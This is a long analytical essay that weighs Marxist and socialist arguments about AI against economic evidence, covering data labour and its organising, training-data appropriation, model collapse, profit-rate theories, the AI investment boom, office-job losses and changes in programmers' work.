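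Secrecy and isolation also make it hard for data workers to organise. Many have signed agreements that forbid them to discuss their work, and those who work at home may never meet a colleague. Workers at Sama nevertheless helped to found the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, which is the subject of Mathenge's documentary in *Data Workers Organizing*. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers in Kenya are seeking accountability for conditions they describe as exploitative.

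In late November 2026, more than 100 people attended the online launch of Data Workers United, a network that aims to connect such efforts across countries. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) lists the examples that inspired it, including works councils at TikTok and two outsourcing firms in Germany, Kenya's Data Labelers Association and the first strikes by content moderators in Spain. The network hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027. A philanthropic organisation linked to eBay's founder funds the network, so it is not yet as independent as a union funded by its members' dues.

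### Exploitation, appropriation or neither?

In *Technology creates monsters. The impact of artificial intelligence on work*, published in International Viewpoint, Eliana Como calls AI a system of exploitation, particularly of millions of data workers. Ulbricht also argues, in *AI Under Capital*, that companies extract vast amounts of surplus value from these workers. This is a straightforward application of Marx's theory, under which even a lawyer paid $400 an hour would be exploited if the work added more value than that.

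The theory does not fit people whose books and forum posts are in the training data. They did not sell their labour power to an AI company, and many wrote for pleasure or for a different employer. "Unpaid appropriation" describes their situation better. Marx allowed for this in *Capital*, where he noted that capital annexes other people's science as well as their labour. Pasquinelli accordingly treats the profits of AI companies largely as a rent on collective knowledge.

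Defenders of the companies reply that nobody has lost anything. They compare training an AI model to a law student reading hundreds of library books, who owes the authors no share of a later salary. In June 2025 a US federal judge accepted a similar argument, ruling that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay authors about $1.5 billion over the pirated books.

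The comparison with a student answers the charge of theft well but the socialist complaint less well, because no company owns a student or can rent out a million copies of one to replace writers. Writers may lose work to a system that learned from writing like theirs, and the gains go to its owners.

That doesn't mean each writer should receive a royalty. Suppose a company divides $10 billion among everyone whose text it used, in proportion to length. A novelist whose ten books contain 1.5 million of the 15 trillion tokens in the training data would receive $1,000. Hardly any single contribution matters much, although the model could not exist without the whole. If anyone has a strong claim, it is society at large, which is what socialists who talk about the general intellect have in mind.

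### Learning without human answers

Models can learn some abilities without human examples. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained this way without worked solutions at this stage. Its score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

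This is a serious problem for the labour theory of automation, because no worker first performed the steps that the model discovered. It also weakens the claim that AI depends on human work, but does not refute it. R1-Zero started from a model already trained on an enormous quantity of text, much of it written by people. People also devised the mathematics, the programming languages and many of the tests.

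In fields without automatic tests, criteria written by professionals partly take their place. But a model can practise against the same criteria thousands of times, so an hour of expert work on them can contribute much more to training than an hour spent writing examples to copy. When a model proves a theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, it relies on their earlier results, but the proof did not come from them.

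### Does AI run out of human material?

Pasquinelli argues in his lecture that AI has an inner limit, model collapse, in which a model's performance declines when it trains on text or images that earlier models generated. He compares this to Marx's falling rate of profit, because AI companies would be undermining the living human work they depend on.

The effect is real. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, and a model that imitates the language perfectly writes 1,000 sentences. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the phrase. If none does, a second model that learns only from those sentences will not learn the phrase, and neither will later models trained in the same way. In the 2024 experiments by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues that Pasquinelli cites, a passage about medieval architecture had degenerated into a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation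 of models.

But those experiments mostly replaced the human text with generated text, which developers do not have to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the collapse did not occur. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced, but stays below 1.65 times its initial level if the data accumulates. However, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Developers can reduce that danger by filtering the data, and in mathematics and programming they can keep only the answers that pass a test.

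Pasquinelli called his argument an exploratory hypothesis, but he also said that language models were "increasingly struggling to generate consistent outputs" because of model collapse. The models' progress over the following year contradicts this. His prediction that AI companies would compete for new human material is better supported. They now pay lawyers and doctors to produce it, and Dachwitz mentions a data worker in Chile, Susana Opazo, who films her housework so that robots can learn from it.

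## Can AI yield profit if only human labour creates value?

AI companies still need human work, but they spend enormous sums on chips, buildings and electricity. In Marx's theory, that looks like a poor way to make a profit, because only workers produce surplus value. An owner's rate of profit is the surplus value divided by everything laid out on machines, materials and wages:

rate of profit = s/(c + v)

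When machines replace workers, spending on machinery and materials grows while spending on wages falls. Surplus value falls too, unless each remaining worker produces more of it. Marx concluded that the rate of profit tends to fall as mechanisation spreads, although the first owner to mechanise gains. By this reasoning, a company with no workers should earn no profit.

### How an automated industry can earn a profit

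Marx explained how industries with few workers can be profitable by arguing that surplus value does not stay where workers produce it. Investors move from industries with low returns to those with high returns. Output falls and prices rise in the industries they leave, while prices fall in the industries they enter, until the rate of profit is roughly the same everywhere.

Suppose an economy has two sectors, and workers in both produce surplus value equal to their wages.

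| | c | v | s | Rate of profit on its own | Profit at the common rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sector | 990 | 10 | 10 | 1% | 273 |
| Labour-intensive sector | 100 | 400 | 400 | 80% | 137 |
| Both together | 1,090 | 410 | 410 | 27% | 410 |

The common rate of profit is 410/1,500, or about 27 per cent. The automated sector has two-thirds of the capital, so it receives two-thirds of the profit, or about 273. Its own workers produced only 10 of that. Workers in the other sector produced the rest, which reaches the automated sector through prices.

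The economist Branko Milanovic applied this argument to AI in a 2026 essay, *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, which Jacobin reprinted in July. He expects automation to increase demand for work that people do better than machines, or that customers prefer a person to do, such as nursing, coaching, fine cooking and the best teaching. He writes that an artificial ice skater might be just as beautiful as a human one, but people would probably appreciate it less. He argues that AI can be very profitable as long as such work expands, but that the rate of profit will head for zero if AI takes over the whole economy.

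In the example, a labour-intensive sector a quarter of the size would bring the common rate of profit down to about 10 per cent, and without that sector the automated sector would earn only its own rate of 1 per cent. One reader of Milanovic's essay doubted that the labour-intensive sector would last, because children who grow up with AI writing and music may never learn to like what humans make.

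Milanovic also thinks the overall rate of profit might rise, but moving workers from one sector to the other would not be enough to raise it. Suppose that before automation the same workforce earned the same 410 in wages but used only 590 of machines and materials. The rate of profit was then 410/1,000, or 41 per cent. Automation adds 500 of machines and materials, and the rate drops to 27 per cent even though the displaced workers all find jobs in the second sector. It could rise only if more people worked, if each produced more surplus value, or if machines became cheaper.

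### Too little profit or too few customers?

Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Trotskyist economist, argued in *Late Capitalism* (1972) that capitalism could automate some industries completely but never all of them, because total surplus value would shrink as workers disappeared from production. Roberts (2018), a British Marxist economist, argues that as machines replace labour, profitability falls, owners invest less, and slumps become more severe "well before" anyone builds an economy run by robots.

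Other socialists blame crises on a lack of consumer demand. They argue that if AI takes people's wages away, they can't buy what it produces. On both accounts factories close and goods go unsold, but the remedies conflict. A general pay rise would help if the problem were weak demand, whereas on Roberts's account it would reduce profits further. Marx can be cited for either view. In the second volume of *Capital* he noted that wages generally rise just before a crisis, and in the third he traced crises to the restricted consumption of the masses.

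Milanovic uses both arguments, and says that early twentieth-century Marxists such as Rosa Luxemburg and Henryk Grossman already expected mechanisation to destroy profit. That is true of Grossman, but Luxemburg worried mainly about where capitalists would find buyers. She joked that the falling rate of profit would end capitalism at about the time the sun burned out.

### Okishio's theorem

In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved a result that many economists regard as a refutation of Marx's law. Owners adopt a new method only if it lowers their costs at current prices. Okishio showed that if real wages stay the same and competition equalises profit rates again, the new common rate cannot be lower than the old one.

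An economy that produces only corn shows why. Growing 100 tonnes takes 50 tonnes of seed and ten workers, who are paid three tonnes each. The outlay is 80 tonnes and the profit is 20, a rate of 25 per cent. A new method grows the same 100 tonnes with 60 tonnes of seed and five workers. The outlay falls to 75 tonnes, and the rate of profit rises to 33 per cent. Yet the organic composition of capital has more than doubled, from 50/30 to 60/15, which on Marx's account should have pushed the rate down.

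Marx got a different result because he held the rate of surplus value constant. In the corn economy it rises from 67 to 167 per cent, since each worker produces far more for the same pay. If owners kept it at 67 per cent by paying each worker 4.8 tonnes instead of three, the rate of profit would fall to 19 per cent. So Marx's law holds in this economy if workers get a large share of the gains, but not if they get none. If AI weakens workers' bargaining power, as most socialists expect, Okishio's assumption is the more realistic one. That gives socialists who fear AI's effect on wages less reason to expect it to ruin profits.

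In *The Okishio Theorem*, the American Marxist economist Andrew Kliman (2005) thinks the theorem proves less than its supporters believe. He accepts the mathematics but points to a hidden assumption that firms sell their output at the same prices they paid for their inputs. If innovation never stops, prices keep falling between purchase and sale. In his example, output grows by 10 per cent in each period and labour by 1.2 per cent, so prices measured in labour time fall by about 8 per cent. The rate of profit falls from 22 to 15 per cent, although with stable prices it would have risen to 25 per cent.

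Kliman's owners still end each period with more wheat and iron than they started with. They show losses because he counts in labour time, or in money that represents a fixed amount of it, whereas actual money usually loses value through inflation. But his argument describes a real danger for anyone who buys expensive AI chips shortly before better ones appear at the same price.

Empirical studies have not settled the argument. Li, Gu and Liang studied American non-financial companies from 1947 to 2018 and found that, after allowing for changes in real wages, a rising organic composition went with a higher rate of profit in the long run, as Okishio would expect. Marxists can cite Esteban Maito, who found a downward trend in the average rate of profit of 14 countries since the nineteenth century, with partial recoveries. The findings are compatible because rising wages could have caused some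 of the decline.

### An economy without workers

In 1898 the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev imagined an economy in which machines do all the work and there is still a profit, without any human labour. Suppose 100 machines wear out in a year and in that time build 120 new ones. If r is the rate of profit, then 100(1 + r) = 120, so r is 20 per cent. The price of a machine does not affect the result, because it is the same on both sides of the equation.

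Roberts replies that Dmitriev misunderstood value under capitalism. He argues that goods must be sold for money as well as being useful, and that only labour creates the value a sale realises, so an economy of robots would no longer be capitalist. But this reply depends mostly on how Roberts defines value and capitalism. Someone who started the year with 100 machines and ended it with 120 would still call the difference a profit, even if the economy no longer counted as capitalist.

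Dmitriev's example also reveals a gap in the claim that full automation drives the rate of profit to zero. If no labour goes into making the machines, then in Marx's terms they eventually have no value either. Constant capital, wages and surplus value are then all zero, and the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. The automated sector in the table earned only 1 per cent because its machines had taken a great deal of labour to make. If other machines had built most of them, so that c was 99 instead of 990, the sector would earn about 9 per cent with the same few workers.

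The missing customers are not a decisive problem either. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki (1899–1970) showed that capitalists can be one another's customers. Ignore government and foreign trade, and assume that workers spend everything they earn. Income consists of wages and profits, while spending consists of workers' consumption, capitalists' consumption and investment. Income and spending are equal, and workers' consumption cancels out wages, so

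profits = investment + capitalists' consumption.

Another reader of Milanovic's essay objected that if wages are zero and owners spend $30 billion on mansions and $70 billion on new data centres, their profits come to $100 billion. *Fish and microchips* (2016), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, similarly argues that someone must own the robots and will spend, invest or save what they earn. If they save too much, the central bank can usually encourage borrowing by adjusting monetary policy.

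Kalecki's equation does not guarantee that owners will spend enough. They invest when they expect a return, and they may not expect one from a data centre that serves only the owners of other data centres. But an economy run for a small class of rich owners is at least possible, so anyone who believes that mass unemployment must end capitalism needs another argument.

### Rent on a monopoly

A Marxist can accept that AI is profitable and still deny that it creates value. In 1984 Tessa Morris-Suzuki argued in *New Left Review* that, as robots take over manufacturing, profit comes increasingly from workers who develop software and new knowledge, so companies must keep innovating. Steedman (1985), in *Robots and Capitalism*, agreed that the theory of the automated economy needed urgent attention, even if full automation never arrived.

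More recent writers often explain AI profits as rent. In Marx's theory, rent is a share of the surplus value that workers produce elsewhere, which owners can claim because they control something others need and can't easily reproduce. A landowner with the only waterfall in a valley can charge the mill that uses it. A patent, a scarce chip or a popular cloud platform could work in the same way. In the two-sector example, the automated sector received 273 under competition. If its owners could also keep competitors out, they could charge higher prices and take more, leaving the other sector with less than 137.

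The former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis goes further, arguing that rent has replaced profit and "technofeudalism" has replaced capitalism. Roberts, in *HM 2025 part two*, replies that technical superiority explains much of the big technology companies' success, and that new rivals eventually threaten every monopoly. He estimates that rents make up no more than 20 per cent of value added in any major economy. *Beyond techno-feudalism* (2026), an article in the journal *Capital & Class*, also treats the AI boom as a product of capitalism, specifically in its monopoly and financial form.

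Roberts's figure counts against the idea that capitalism has ended, but an average for a whole economy can't show how much of the AI industry's income is rent. Nvidia is the best candidate for a large rent, since it supplies 80 to 90 per cent of the specialised chips. Companies that sell access to models are in a weaker position, because they compete on price and their customers can switch to free models.

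### Could an AI be a worker?

The puzzle would disappear if an AI could itself create value. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), the media scholars Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff treated the AI of their time as constant capital, like any other machine. But Marx reserved value creation for human beings partly because of their ability to plan and adapt. He wrote that the worst architect is better than the best bee because the architect first builds in imagination. The book argues that an AGI with equally general abilities could have labour power too, and that capitalism could then in principle continue without human beings.

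The Marxist writer Ian Wright also bases his answer on ability, arguing in the magazine Cosmonaut that machines have particular causal powers, whereas human powers are universal. Even if robot taxi drivers learned to spot new business opportunities, he wrote, only people could reprogram them, upgrade them or invent a form of transport that made them obsolete. This distinction is hard to defend when AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it.

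Some of Wright's critics reject his whole approach. In an online discussion called *Why machines don't create value*, a contributor with the username ALB complained that Wright treats value as a thing and that his argument allows for future machines that produce surplus value. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) questions Wright's claim that Marx said labour is the source of profit because only labour can "work harder and work smarter".

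If value is a social relation, whether an AI creates it depends less on the AI's abilities than on its legal and economic position. Wage workers own the labour power they sell, whereas today's AI systems own nothing and the companies that run them keep everything the systems earn. In this respect, AI systems resemble slaves more than wage workers. The comparison doesn't settle whether AI creates value, because Marxists also disagree about whether slaves on cotton plantations, who produced for the world market, created surplus value.

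The answer makes a great difference to the theory, though it would not change how much money a company has. In the earlier example, the automated sector has 990 in constant capital. If 500 of that pays for running AI systems and is counted as wages, with the same rate of surplus value as before, v and s each become 510, and the sector's rate of profit on its own rises from 1 to 51 per cent. Because the forecast depends so heavily on a definition, neither investors nor socialists can use the theory to predict what full automation would do to profits.

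### The investment boom

Investment in AI is the largest current test of these theories. John Bellamy Foster reports in "The Fetishism of AI" (Monthly Review, republished in Janata Weekly) that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent $150 billion on capital investment in 2022 and $360 billion in 2025, and planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Twenty-one other large American companies, including Walmart, ExxonMobil and the biggest carmakers, expected to spend a combined $180 billion.

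Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, sees the AI boom as a response to falling profitability elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) cost roughly $5 million to train, GPT-4 (2023) reportedly cost about $100 million, and projections for later models reach $1 billion. Timcke takes this as a sign that the organic composition of capital is rising rapidly, but admits that it is not proof, because the leading AI companies had not published audited accounts. More efficient chips and methods could reduce constant capital, but he thinks competition makes companies use the savings to build larger models. He expects a great deal of capital to be destroyed through takeovers, a crash or AI being turned into a regulated utility.

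His evidence for weak revenue is mixed. He says that serving another user costs almost nothing, but also that OpenAI loses money on each request. He puts Anthropic's annual revenue at $5 billion in one place and at $47 billion by mid-2026 in another. The later figure is hard to reconcile with a lasting failure to find paying customers. OpenAI fits his account better. In *Just one big trade*, Roberts (2026) reports that it was on course to use up $17 billion of cash in 2026 and that its losses were projected to reach $85 billion by 2028.

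Foster starts from almost the opposite problem. He belongs to a school founded by the American Marxists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy, who argued in *Monopoly Capital* (1966) that giant firms make more profit than they can find good uses for. Stagnation follows unless something absorbs the surplus, as the railways did in the nineteenth century. On this view, AI companies can keep investing for a long time without earning much, because finance and the state support them. Foster notes that five big firms spent $561 billion on AI from 2023 to 2025 and received only $35 billion in income from it. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, since a data centre finished in late 2025 had hardly begun to earn anything. Foster thinks the firms expect Washington to rescue them if the boom collapses.

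Roberts predicts that the bubble will burst before AI pays off, as happened with the railways and the internet. He writes that to earn a 10 per cent return, the biggest data-centre companies would need $2–5 trillion of extra revenue a year, on top of their present $1.5 trillion. He does not give the profit margin he assumes, though the estimate depends heavily on it. A 10 per cent return on $3 trillion of capital is $300 billion, which requires $3 trillion of sales at a 10 per cent margin but only $1 trillion at 30 per cent.

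Roberts also says the companies finance one another. Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia, Nvidia invests in OpenAI, and OpenAI spends the money on Microsoft's data centres, so the same dollars count as revenue more than once. In February 2026, the World Socialist Web Site warned that such deals can create a false impression of health. It also reported that Amazon's share price fell when the company announced plans to invest $200 billion that year. New Left Review's *After AI* adds that the companies are passing some of the risk to lenders who may not understand it.

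Kalecki's equation explains why profits can look excellent in the meantime. One company's investment is another company's sales, so spending on data centres immediately appears as profit for chip makers and builders, whether or not anyone makes money from using AI. This fits a figure Roberts cites, that Nvidia and the big data-centre companies accounted for about 80 per cent of the recent rise in American non-financial companies' profits. Those profits would shrink quickly if the investment stopped.

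A crash would therefore be weak evidence for Marx's law, because Kalecki's followers, Foster and many mainstream economists would have expected one too. The theories differ more over what happens once AI is in general use. Roberts accepts that it may eventually raise profitability, at workers' expense. Okishio's theorem points to a higher rate of profit if real wages stay flat, whereas Milanovic argues that profits depend on growth in the work people still do. If profits stayed high for many years while human employment collapsed in every sector, that would be strong evidence against Milanovic's version of Marx's theory.

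## Is AI making workers unnecessary?

By late 2026, AI had not made workers in general unnecessary. American employers had fewer office staff than in 2023, but the rest of the economy had added far more jobs than offices had lost. Socialists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Marx argued that machines continually push workers out of their jobs, while some of his present-day followers put more weight on slow economic growth or cheap labour.

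### Where displaced workers go

Several economists of Marx's time claimed that a machine frees enough capital to employ the workers it displaces. Marx replied in *Capital* with the example of a carpet factory. Its owner pays 100 workers £30 a year each, £3,000 in all, and spends another £3,000 on materials. He then dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 saved in wages on machinery. His outlay is still £6,000, but only £1,500 of it now pays wages. The machine makers gain some work, though less than the carpet workers lose, because the £1,500 spent on machinery covers materials and profit as well as wages.

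The dismissed workers join the reserve army of labour, the unemployed and underemployed people whose competition for jobs holds wages down. Some find work when other capital expands. But as the organic composition of capital rises, it takes more and more capital to employ the same number of people. If half of a capital of £1,000 goes on wages, the wage fund is £500. If the share spent on wages falls to a fifth, the capital must grow to £2,500 to keep the wage fund at £500.

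Marx noted that the reserve army can grow without any dismissals, through "the more difficult absorption of the additional labouring population", when young people can't find a first job. He also observed that many people ended up as servants. The 1861 census of England and Wales counted 1.2 million servants, slightly more than the number of people working in textile factories and mines combined.

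The English economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery in 1821. He imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages and makes £2,000 profit. One year, half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, and the other half produce £7,500 of food and other necessities. After taking his usual £2,000, the capitalist has only £5,500 left for wages. His profit is unchanged, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people.

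Liu (2025) argues in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* that Ricardo took technological unemployment more seriously than Marx did. Ricardo thought displaced workers might find jobs only if the rich hired more servants or the country went to war, whereas Marx expected capitalists to find new uses for cheap labour. The comparison is fair if one remembers that Marx also expected the reserve army of unemployed workers to be permanent, growing in slumps and shrinking in booms.

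Delivery and taxi apps keep their own reserve armies of labour. Matthew Cole, who studies technology and work at the University of Sussex, writes in *The Digital Economy is Destroying Our Lives and Our Planet* that the apps keep many workers logged in, which makes each more likely to accept low pay. Delivery workers spend 39 per cent of their time waiting. In New York in 2022 they earned an average of $7.09 an hour before tips.

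### Too little growth

In late 2020 Aaron Benanav, an American economic historian, and the writer Jason E. Smith published books that rejected the idea that machines were causing a shortage of jobs. Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work*, agreed that demand for labour was weak but gave a different explanation:

1. After the Second World War, the United States shared its technology with Cold War allies such as West Germany and Japan. By the 1960s their firms were underselling American ones.
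2. More and more countries built factories for export, until the world had too much manufacturing capacity.
3. Prices and profit rates fell, so firms invested less and output grew more slowly.
4. No other industry replaced manufacturing as a source of rapid growth. Whole economies slowed down and created fewer jobs.
5. Most people can't afford to stay unemployed, so they take part-time, insecure or badly paid work. The result is underemployment more than mass unemployment.

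Benanav's main tool is an identity that holds for any industry:

growth of employment = growth of output – growth of productivity.

He applied it to French manufacturing, among other cases.

| Growth per year | Output | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–73 | 5.9% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| 2001–17 | 0.9% | 2.7% | –1.7% |

If new machines had caused the job losses, productivity should have grown faster than before. Instead, it grew more slowly. That alone would have helped employment, but output growth slowed twice as much. Worldwide, manufacturing output grew by 7.1 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1.6 per cent a year between 2008 and 2014. Benanav also pointed out that German and Japanese firms used about 60 per cent more robots per worker than American firms. Yet in 2017 manufacturing employed 17 per cent of workers in Germany, 15 per cent in Japan and 8 per cent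 in the United States.

These figures are strong evidence against a sudden wave of automation before 2020, but they do not fully establish Benanav's explanation. An identity can't show causation, and output and productivity affect each other. Better machines make goods cheaper, and firms that expect poor sales put off buying machines. The robot comparison is also ambiguous. If, as Benanav himself says, robots help German and Japanese firms take sales from competitors abroad, they may protect jobs in one country by destroying them in another.

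Smith blamed stagnation on the growth of what Marxists call unproductive labour, such as selling and banking, which circulates or distributes value without creating any. Radical Philosophy's *Android paranoia*, a review of both books, describes his example of air conditioners. China makes 80 per cent of them, and one company, Gree, makes a third of all household units, but many small shops sell them. Productivity rises much faster in the factory than in the shop, so over time a smaller share of workers produces the surplus value that pays for everyone else, which reduces profits and investment. In *The Upstarts and the Mandarins* (2020), a conversation with the philosopher Tony Smith, he said a technological transformation of the rich economies was "neither currently underway nor imminent".

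In *Repoliticising the future of work*, Manche and Carbonell (2022) are sympathetic to both authors but think they exaggerate the spread of insecure work. The share of French employees with permanent contracts fell only from 86.4 per cent in 2007 to 84.6 per cent in 2017, despite a severe economic crisis.

### Does the economy decide everything?

Benanav and Smith both treated slow growth as evidence that no technological revolution was under way. Cole (2022), in *(Infra)structural discontinuity*, argues that growth is an unreliable guide to whether a new technological era has begun. He thinks that AI and digital platforms began one by changing institutions as well as machines. Applied to Benanav and Smith, his argument implies that they reject technological determinism but fall into economic determinism by assuming that the economy determines what happens to technology.

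Other socialists have made similar criticisms. Workers' Liberty's *Automation will not abolish work* (2021) points out that Benanav's theory barely covers recent technology. In Socialist Project's *Post-Capitalist Futures?*, Brent Toye writes that class struggle is "strangely absent" from Benanav's account of the economy. For example, employers also use machines to weaken skilled workers, which might not show up in national employment figures. Toye adds that governments promoted the growth of finance, whereas Benanav treats it as a by-product of overcapacity.

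The charge applies more to Smith's forecast than to Benanav, who wrote that the breakthroughs people had wrongly predicted before could still come at any time. In the second part of his New Left Review essay, he called technology a possible "secondary cause" of weak demand for labour. His example was farming, which employed 47 per cent of Italy's workers in 1950. New fertilisers, crops and machines brought that share below 5 per cent by 2010, and nothing in the labour market guaranteed the displaced workers new jobs. By Benanav's reasoning, AI could displace office workers in the same way.

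### The missing office jobs

The best-known evidence that AI has begun to make workers unnecessary comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used monthly data on millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment in each age group from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 until mid-2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. There was no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations. The losses were mainly in jobs where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work or learn.

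The 13 per cent figure allows for anything that affected all jobs at a firm equally, such as a fall in its sales. It could still reflect something other than AI that affected junior staff in particular occupations. Software companies, for instance, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. But the pattern was much the same when technology firms were excluded.

In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found practically no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours up to 2024. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) links survey answers from 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. The result is an average over workers of all ages, which could hide losses among the youngest, and it covers a period before AI could carry out long tasks by itself.

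A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and names AI as a possible cause.

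This is the less visible way in which Marx thought the reserve army could grow. In an earlier essay, *Nowhere to Go* (Brooklyn Rail, 2017), Smith thought that AI would probably affect accounting, finance and other business services first, and that people who lost those jobs would have to take low-paid work in personal services. The report's totals fit the first half of this prediction but can't confirm the second, because they don't show where would-be office workers went instead.

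Benanav's theory fits the pattern less well. Slow growth should reduce demand for most kinds of labour, but the losses were in office work, while total employment rose by 3.7 million. However, a gap between employment and its earlier trend isn't enough to identify the cause. Higher interest rates, overhiring in 2021 and 2022, and moving work abroad may all have contributed.

Productivity statistics may offer a better, though imperfect, test. American output per hour outside farming grew by about 1.8 per cent a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2025, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but slower than the 2.1 per cent average since 1947. In the third quarter of 2025, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, according to the first official estimate, but output grew by 5.4 per cent, so employers still needed slightly more hours of work.

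These figures don't rule out large effects on office workers. Suppose AI now does all the work of the 1.5 million missing employees. They would have made up about 1 per cent of the American workforce, so replacing them would raise output per worker by roughly 1 per cent, or 0.3 per cent a year since early 2023. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one quarter to the next. AI could therefore shut many graduates out of office careers long before anyone could detect the effect in national productivity figures.

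### Agents that were "undelivered"

Benanav returned to AI in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, a reply to the critic Evgeny Morozov that mostly defends his own plan for a socialist economy. He wrote that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out complex tasks by themselves, "are repeatedly announced but remain undelivered". He took this as a sign that generative AI was unreliable in general.

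By late 2026 that was no longer true. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models have since reached as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. METR estimates that the length doubles every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

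Agents now do commercial work on this scale. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub used them to rebuild the software behind its coding assistant, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. One engineer directed most of the work, with support from a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

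METR's results measure what AI can do, not how many people it replaces. A model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to catch its failures. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that METR can check, while many jobs consist partly of deciding what needs doing and taking responsibility for it. A firm might also respond to cheaper software by ordering much more of it.

So Smith was wrong to say that no technological transformation was imminent, and it is no longer reasonable to assume that office work will be hard to automate. His account of companies buying back shares instead of investing is also out of date, because investment in AI has boomed. Benanav's explanation of what happened to manufacturing before 2020 is largely unaffected, because these AI systems did not exist then.

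Benanav's identity also remains useful. If AI raises productivity by 3 per cent a year, employment rises by 1 per cent a year in an economy growing by 4 per cent, but falls by 2 per cent a year in one growing by 1 per cent. Slow growth and automation are therefore less like rival explanations than he suggested, because the slower an economy grows, the more jobs a given improvement in AI will eliminate.

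### Where people cost less than machines

Other socialists think employers automate so little because labour is cheap. Pompougnac (2026), in *AI and the Class Struggle*, writes that since the early 2000s the number of jobs worldwide has risen while productivity gains have shrunk, despite the digital revolution. He blames labour reforms and pressure from employers, which make workers cheaper than machines. Textile companies, for example, moved their work to barely automated factories in countries such as Bangladesh.

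The argument that low wages discourage automation goes back to Marx, who wrote that English employers ignored an American stone-breaking machine because the men who broke stones by hand earned so little. It also implies that automation slows itself down. According to Radical Philosophy, Smith thought that workers who lose their jobs to automation crowd into low-paid sectors such as logistics, where their presence makes machines less worthwhile. He concluded that a society based on wages could never automate everything.

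Cheap labour probably explains much of why clothing factories have automated so little, although sewing is also technically difficult to automate. Benanav notes that machines have trouble handling fabric, and that the last major innovation in sewing was the Singer machine of the 1850s. Even so, he writes, some companies in China and Bangladesh have started to use sewing robots.

Low wages give people who work at a computer less protection from automation, because a firm can rent an AI model for a few minutes at a time, whereas it has to buy a costly sewing robot for each workplace. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* also found that the cost of using a model as good as the one behind the first version of ChatGPT fell by a factor of more than 280 in about two years. Benanav therefore seems wrong to claim, in his reply to Morozov, that AI differs from solar power because its costs are not falling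 rapidly, even if the newest models remain expensive to run.

If employers automate wherever a machine costs less than the wages it saves, they are likely to start with well-paid work that AI does well, such as programming. This prediction fits the American evidence better than Pompougnac's doubts about widespread automation do. He does accept that AI is disrupting the work of secretaries, web developers and receptionists, and he wants measures to protect these workers.

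## What does AI do to the people who work with it?

AI may change the daily work of people who keep their jobs. In recent studies, people who let AI do a task for them usually learned less from it, and workers whose pace is set by software reported more stress, although some workers also say AI has made their jobs more enjoyable. Many socialists blame the harm on who owns the technology, which is a separate claim and harder to test.

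### From writing code to checking it

Suppose Ana is a programmer at a company that sells booking software to hotels. She used to write one new feature a week. Now an AI system writes the code, and she checks five features a week, corrects the mistakes and approves the result. AI could alienate her in all four ways that Marx distinguished: from her product, her activity, her human capacities and other people.

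Ana never owned her code, so legally AI has not separated her further from her product. But she used to know the code as only the person who wrote it can. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. The AI group scored 89 per cent on the programming tasks and the others 69 per cent. But immediately afterwards, only 48 per cent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85 per cent of the others. If Ana's corrections help train the next model, her product also gains power over her, because she is improving a system that may replace her.

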